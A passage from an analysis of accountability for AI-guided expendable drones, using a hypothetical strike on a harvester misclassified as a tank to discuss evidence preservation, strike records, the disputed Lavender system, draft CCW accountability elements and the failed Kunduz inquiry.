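| Tests, legal review and update history | What officials and the manufacturer knew | The ministry and the manufacturer |

When an expendable drone explodes, it destroys some of the most important evidence about the attack. The control station may have a copy of the last images if the link worked, but there may be none if it failed. Attacks in which the software operated with the least human control are therefore likely to leave the least evidence of what it did. After the Kunduz attack, investigators could question the crew about why they chose the building, but the farm case has no equivalent witness.

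Part of the drone sometimes survives an attack. Investigators read code from the wreckage after the strike in Zaporizhzhia, but the code showed only what the drone could recognise.

An army could preserve much of the evidence by saving an exact copy of the software and settings before each launch. Investigators could then film the same model of harvester from many angles and count how often the software classified it as a tank. This would show whether the mistake was typical, but not exactly what the drone's camera recorded during the attack. The drone could also send back one image with its position, the label and the score before it dived, if the link still worked.

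The Cove proposes keeping a record of every strike based on an AI recommendation. Each record would include the model, its confidence score, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Higher headquarters would collect these records and look for patterns. For example, if three different units each hit a harvester, the strikes might look like separate accidents until someone compared the records.

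The same article discusses Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, to show what happens without such records. Journalists reported that intelligence personnel approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military rejects that account and says the system is a database that assists human analysts. The Cove argues that even if the military is right, its procedures were not documented well enough to withstand independent review. Lavender concerns people rather than tanks, but a dispute over the harvester could be just as hard to resolve.

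The December draft of the CCW elements would require states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating these weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered three days before the elements were adopted, explains that such oversight should let a human assess whether the weapon's use meets legal obligations. In the farm case, a named commander made that assessment before launch, so the army could formally satisfy the requirement, but this would not help much if nobody had given him the information he needed.

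The draft also required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. An army that quickly decided that attacking the harvester was an honest mistake might see nothing to investigate, although only an investigation could establish whether the mistake was honest. Because the mechanisms are internal, the army could investigate itself, and the draft did not require it to preserve the software, publish its findings or inform the family. In September the group dropped a traceability requirement that might have led armies to keep better records.

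After the Kunduz attack, Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body set up under Additional Protocol I. The inquiry needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, which neither gave. The farmer's family would face the same obstacle if the army refused to open its files. The CCW expert group could use its new two-year mandate to propose that, after every attack by a weapon that selects its own targets, armies keep the order, the software and any surviving images, and give independent investigators confidential access to them.
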